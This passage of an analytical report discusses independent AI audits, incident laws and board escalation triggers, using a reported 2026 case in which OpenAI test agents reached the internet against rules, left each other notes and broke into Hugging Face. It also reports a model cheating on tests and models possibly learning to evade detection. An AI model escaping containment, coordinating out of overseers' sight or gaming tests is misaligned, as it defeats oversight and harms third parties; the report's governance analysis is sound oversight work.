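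Apollo's terms protect readers best. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, rather like an auditor issuing a qualified opinion.

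But the assessors have much less access than employees do. Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised and selected, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). thezvi notes that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

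Goodfire's work is hard to count as an audit. A company benefits from specialists who help it debug a training run, but thezvi compares such help to contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI publicly said they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company plans further assessments, including an eight-week follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 on how test results affect the decision to release a model. OpenAI accepted four capable assessors voluntarily, and employee-like access for outsiders is a new idea that may take time to arrange. But the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the company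 is retreating from it. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that when he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

The rule about whom assessors may talk to could matter most for whether warnings reach them. A financial auditor who hears an odd rumour can ask to speak to the bookkeeper, but an OpenAI engineer cannot take a concern to Apollo unless the company has put her on its list. The October dismissals give her another reason to keep quiet.

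### Should the law require audits?

Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for legislation that would require some AI developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

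Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development on November 30. He called for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and perhaps a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Some critics think outside audits are the wrong kind of remedy. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". When Amodei first proposed outside evaluators in September, Representative Ted Lieu welcomed them but wrote that they would have limited effect if companies could not control their models (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reprints the message). Lieu is right that an audit cannot control a model. A regulator or a board could learn from an audit that a company had lost control, but this would be useful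 only if one of them could then stop the work.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do them and what would give them force. An unwilling company could write a report that met the rules and revealed little. Anthropic itself, thezvi points out, wrote one framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another for its own use.

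There may also be too few people who can do the work. If a law covered ten developers and each published two risk reports a year, auditing every report would require twenty audits a year the size of Apollo's.

- One audit: 6 people × 4 months = 24 person-months
- All audits: 20 × 24 = 480 person-months, or 40 people working all year
- With a separate audit for each of the four risk areas in Anthropic's framework: 160 people

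That is tiny compared with the staff of a large accounting firm. But AI developers want to hire the same specialists, and a handful of organisations currently supply most of the assessors. A shortage of this size supports phasing audits in, starting with the largest developers, but it is a weak argument against requiring audits at all.

The lack of agreed measures is a more serious problem. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR did not consider any figure in that range reliable. Counts of incidents are no more reliable. METR's 44 covered several developers, whereas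 California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" at that company alone. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which offers advice on designing tests and which OpenAI hopes will inform future standards. Its experience is valuable, but a developer that drafted the standards for its own audits would have a conflict of interest.

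Auditors can make some checks, however, without measuring how dangerous a system is. OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. An auditor with a list of the safeguards a company says it uses could have found this out by asking to see each one working. A law could require this kind of audit now and leave judgements about danger until assessors agree on how to make them.

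Developers also fear that assessors could carry valuable information to rivals, and an assessor with deep access is another target for hackers who want to steal a model. A paper from the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) draws on 39 experts and on workshops held in late 2025. It matches kinds of access to the risks they create and suggests ways to reduce those risks. Accounting firms face a similar conflict when they audit two competitors, and they manage it with confidentiality rules and separate teams. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control how assessors handle information, but not to let a company decide which conclusions they may publish.

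A weak audit can also do harm by reassuring people. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw in its safeguards. If an audit that would catch 60% of such flaws finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9% (0.08 / 0.88). An equally careful audit that covers only a quarter of the places where the flaw could be would catch 15%, so if it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18% (0.17 / 0.97). Either way, the developer could announce that independent experts had found no serious problem. A board that relaxed its own checks after the narrower audit would probably be worse off than with no audit, as the Post Office was when it was reassured by a review that had tested nothing.

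Clean results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that people would notice worse behaviour too. METR has said it may worry more if later models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

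## Reporting and escalation rules for boards that oversee AI

The assessors now working inside OpenAI may find weak safeguards, but the company's own staff will usually be the first to see a safeguard fail. Directors need rules that require the company to report these failures to them, because many directors don't understand AI well enough to know what to ask for.

### What boards know about AI

Deloitte's *Governance of AI* reports a survey of 695 directors and senior executives in 56 countries, conducted in January and February 2025. Of these, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in mid-2024, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. In April 2026 The Conference Board, a business research group, published answers from 130 executives, largely at US public companies. Only 23% called their board highly fluent in AI.

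Directors' official biographies suggest faster progress. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies now cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. But the directors with cited AI experience make up only 5% of all directors. In a review of Fortune 100 filings, Niemann (2025) found that the experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Most companies that added AI to a biography did so for someone already on the board, so part of the rise comes from new descriptions of existing directors. The research on bank directors showed that even real expertise may not make a board cautious.

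Estimates of how many boards have given AI to a committee vary with the companies studied:

- In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 27% of 146 respondents said their board had written AI into a committee's charter.
- About 40% of Fortune 100 companies told investors in 2025 that a committee oversees AI, up from 11% a year earlier, according to Niemann. The sample was 80 companies, as Randi Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, notes.
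- Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI, and 63% of those named a committee. That makes about 34% of the whole group.

A board can assign AI oversight to a committee without specifying what managers must report. Of the 146 respondents to NACD's survey, 40 reported a charter that covered AI, but only nine said their board had set measures for managers to report on. The other boards presumably receive whatever managers choose to send.

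### Triggers that leave no discretion

A written trigger names an event, the person who must be told about it and a deadline. Anyone who sees the event has to report it, even if they think it harmless. Several earlier warnings were lost because a manager or an on-call engineer judged them too minor to report, and a written trigger removes that decision.

Brown (2026) argues in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* that boards need documented thresholds so that companies do not overlook ambiguous AI failures. Brown advises financial companies on security for Microsoft and sits on several boards.

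Campos and colleagues propose a numerical version for AI developers. The company first sets a limit on risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks a measure of danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and a measure of protection, such as how often its safeguards stop misuse. Once the danger score passes a set level, the protection score must reach a matching level. A board could also require the company to report any shortfall to the board's committee within a day.

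Scores like these depend on analysts' choices, and analysts under pressure can make defensible choices that all push the score in the same direction. Triggers based on events, such as an agent reaching the internet, leave less room for argument, but they have weaknesses too. Staff can decide that a narrowly worded trigger doesn't apply, a broad one can send directors more messages than they can read, and no trigger works if nobody notices the event.

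In the second Boeing ruling, heavy reporting helped the board's defence. This should reassure directors who worry that more reports will give shareholders more to sue over.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began writing triggers of this kind. They will cover attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing other companies' security. On-call staff are also now expected to pause the work if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The plan, as published in August, does not specify which events must go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

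### A safety officer who can reach the directors

When Deloitte asked which managers boards mainly talk to about AI, 72% of respondents named the heads of information or technology and 52% the chief executive. Only 12% named the chief risk officer. Boards therefore hear about AI mostly from people whose projects would be delayed by bad news.

A safety or risk officer can correct this by meeting the committee regularly without other managers present. But how well this works depends on the officer's job security. At Wells Fargo, the branch division's risk officer reported to the head of that division. The committee should therefore have to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

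Warnings can also stop at the safety officer. Anthropic partly addressed this in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which let employees report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also committed to creating a route to a board member for reports about the officer's own conduct. A simpler precaution is to let any engineer who reports a trigger event copy in the committee's chair.

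### Internal audit

Internal auditors can check whether the triggers work. Gomez and colleagues divide what these auditors could examine at an AI developer into three levels, and rate each by how quickly the findings go out of date and how much trouble the audit causes.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters and refusals | Fast | High | High |
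| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a company should start with governance. An auditor could pick 20 security alerts at random from the past three months and find out who heard about each one, when, and what they did. This check needs little knowledge of machine learning and might have revealed that OpenAI's incident teams were not sharing what they knew.

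Yearly audits may be too infrequent for the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart, so about three would go unexamined between yearly audits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, with quick reviews when something changes.

In-house auditors protect secrets better but may lack independence, particularly in a fast-moving company still led by its founders. Outside auditors are more independent, but giving them technical access creates a security risk. One compromise is for an in-house head of audit to bring in outside specialists and give them only the access each job needs, for instance in a secure room where they can read records but not copy them.

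An audit can also fail if its plan only requires auditors to check whether policies exist. The committee that approves the plan should make sure they also check what happened to actual warnings.

### Incident and near-miss logs

A log lets people connect events that different teams saw weeks apart. Each entry should record what happened, who was told, what they decided and what stopped the event from doing more harm. The last item shows whether a control worked or the organization was lucky. It also encourages staff to describe a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, which tends to make people more careful.

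The committee needs only counts of log entries by type, the few most serious entries in full, and a list of promised repairs with dates. Such a list would have helped BP's directors notice that the promised figures on leaks never came.

Staff may write less in a log if they expect lawyers to read every entry, and a rising number of entries is as ambiguous as a rise in hotline reports. An AI developer also has to keep its log where AI agents cannot change it.

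### Advisers who work for the board

In Deloitte's survey, 36% of respondents said their boards regularly brought in outside specialists to discuss AI. The survey does not show who chose these specialists or wrote their instructions. The Post Office's review of Horizon showed how much this matters.

The US rule that makes audit committees responsible for the auditor also lets them hire their own advisers at the company's expense. A committee that oversees AI safety should have the same power in its charter. The committee itself should write the questions for the adviser and receive the full report before managers can edit it.

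Advisers still depend on managers for access, and some hope for further work from the company. A committee can reduce both problems by asking advisers to list everything managers refused to provide and barring their firms from other contracts with the company for a year or two.

### Rehearsals

Of the Fortune 100 companies in Niemann's review, 58% reported simulations or similar exercises for cyberattacks, up from 3% in 2019. Companies write these disclosures themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how demanding the exercises were.

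Brown warns that a board that rehearses only for cyberattacks may be unprepared for an AI failure. People want to know how fast a company responded to a cyberattack, but after an AI failure they will ask, "Why was this system allowed to act this way?" Brown recommends exercises that test the triggers, the committee's decisions and the company's record-keeping.

A planned exercise has a weakness, since everyone knows that the event matters. Soltes found broken hotlines by sending them unexpected questions, and a board could test its triggers in a similar way. With the committee's approval, internal auditors could stage a harmless escape by a test agent one weekend and record whether the news reaches the chair and how long it takes.

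### The bodies at the top of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is below the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its members are managers who assess models and safeguards and make recommendations to the company's leaders.

The committee can ask for a model to be delayed, an unusual power for a board committee, but it can use that power well only if it hears of problems in time. No published rule would have required managers to tell it about the events of May, June or early July.

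Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The company must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly change the business. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

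The trust can therefore change who oversees Anthropic's managers, whereas OpenAI's committee can intervene over a particular model. Electing directors is a slow way to respond to a warning, but it could make managers more candid, because a chief executive who hides bad news from the board may later face directors chosen by people with no financial stake. The trustees are even further from the engineers than the directors are, so they also need a rule about what they must be told.

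### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework must cover internal governance, independent assessments, and how the company responds to incidents. The law does not require a yearly outside audit. Developers must also send the state quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

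Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, but it might still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

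A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The company does not have to state when its directors found out.

SB 53's whistleblower rules do more for directors. Large developers must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. This is close to a legal trigger, but it is slow. A concern that an employee filed on May 26 could lawfully have reached OpenAI's directors in late August, six weeks after the attack. An ordinary email to an executive, like the ones two OpenAI employees sent, might not count as a report.

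New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

In the European Union, developers can follow the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require an internal audit department, but a company without one needs something that does the same job.

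The code also expects independent outside evaluation, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about severe risks to the authorities. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

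These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack qualified, the European deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have been July 25 and California's August 4, both after the harm was done. Incident-reporting laws mainly help governments and other companies learn from an event. Directors need to hear about the smaller events that come before it if they are to stop it.

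### Three triggers and the Hugging Face attack

Suppose that in early 2026 the board of an AI developer had adopted three rules:

1. If an AI agent reaches a network that is off limits to it, whoever notices tells the safety officer the same day.
2. If staff trace a security alert to an AI agent, they pause the test and tell the safety officer at once. The chair of the board's safety committee hears within 24 hours.
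3. Before tests restart after a compromise, the safety officer sends the chair one page on what happened, what has changed and which monitors are running.

OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Applied to the dates in OpenAI's technical report, the rules would have worked as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Rule | Who would have heard | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
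| About May 26 | A team sees agents on the internet against the rules | 1 | Safety officer | 46 days |
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test | 2 | Safety officer, then the chair | 14 days |
| July 5 | Staff find a break-in at administrator level and revoke agents' credentials | 2 | Safety officer, then the chair | 6 days |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | 3 | The chair, before the restart | 4 days |
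| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | None | Nobody, as no one noticed | 3 days |
| July 19 | Staff trace another alert to a hacking test | 2 | Safety officer, then the chair | 8 days too late |

Having one person, the safety officer, hear about what happened in May, June and July would probably have helped most. By July 5 the officer would have known that agents had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages, which the leaders handling that incident did not know. Rebuilding the server would then have looked like an incomplete repair.

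The rules might still not have prevented the attack. The chair could have read the page on July 7, learned that staff had blocked the weakness, and agreed to the restart. No director could have predicted that on July 8 and 9 the agents would use other ways out through the same service, including a weakness nobody had known about. But the page would also have had to list which monitors were running, so the chair would have seen that the automated monitors of the models' reasoning were not, and would have had a reason to wait.

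No developer has published how often such rules would fire, so the time they would take is uncertain. Suppose that in a year the first rule fires 150 times, the second 24 times and the third four times. At half an hour per report, the first rule would take the safety officer 75 hours, or about two working weeks. The second rule would pause 24 tests, perhaps for a few hours each. The chair would get 28 messages, which at half an hour each would take 14 of the 300 or so hours that a director works in a year.

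If one of those 28 messages concerned a real danger, the other 27 would be false alarms, about the same proportion as in the earlier example of 1,000 reports, where it was worth investigating every flag. But if the second rule fired every day, the alerts would take the chair more than 180 hours a year, and the chair would soon stop reading them. In that case, the board should ask to hear immediately only about alerts that involve administrator access or another company's systems, and to receive a monthly count of the rest. To choose its rules, a company can apply the drafts to last year's records and count how often each would have fired.

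Hindsight shaped all three rules. Anyone who knows how the attack unfolded can write triggers that fire on the right days, so the table is weak evidence that these rules would catch the next incident. A board that wrote its rules in April 2026 might have focused on stolen models or help with biological weapons. None of the three rules covers agents leaving notes for each other, which they first did on the message board on May 12. OpenAI's planned triggers cover such notes, but only because agents have now left them.

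Other incidents are a slightly fairer test of these rules. Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, apparently because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Staff could have argued that the first rule did not apply, since nothing had blocked the agents from the internet. The rule would work better if it covered any network the test did not need. Boards should expect to keep rewriting such rules, and they can use each new incident at another company to check whether their own rules would have applied.

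### Companies that only buy AI

Most companies have no test agents to contain and depend on their AI supplier for many of their warnings. The reporting laws do little to help them. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to the state, not to customers, and the law exempts those reports from California's public records act (California Legislature).

A company's contract with its AI supplier should require the supplier to report any incident affecting the model within a fixed number of days, and to give notice before making any change that could alter the model's behaviour. Large buyers can insist on this, but smaller ones may have to accept standard terms. The Post Office's experience suggests that buyers should also ask what the supplier's own staff can see and change in the customer's system.

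The company also needs to know where it uses AI. Only 23% of respondents to NACD's 2025 survey said their board had commissioned an audit to find out. Official lists of AI tools will miss a lot, because employees bring in their own. Niemann cites a US survey in which 58% of employees admitted putting sensitive company information into AI models.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* recommends that managers escalate whenever they find a gap in a high-risk AI system's controls, or when someone uses AI for a purpose the board has ruled out. Buyers of AI systems could add a trigger based on complaints. For example, if five customers or employees report the same unexplained fault within a month, the reports would go to the risk officer, and the supplier could not decide alone that the users were at fault. Five is arbitrary, and a bank with millions of customers would need a higher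 number than a small lender.

When a trigger fires, someone must have the authority to switch the system off, and the business must be able to run without it for a while. A lender that can no longer assess loans by hand will be tempted to explain a warning away. The simplest way for a company that buys an AI system to test its readiness is to turn the system off for a day and see what stops working.

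A small company can manage with a named person, a list of the AI it uses and a log of faults. Its directors should read the log themselves a few times a year, since few layers of management separate them from it.
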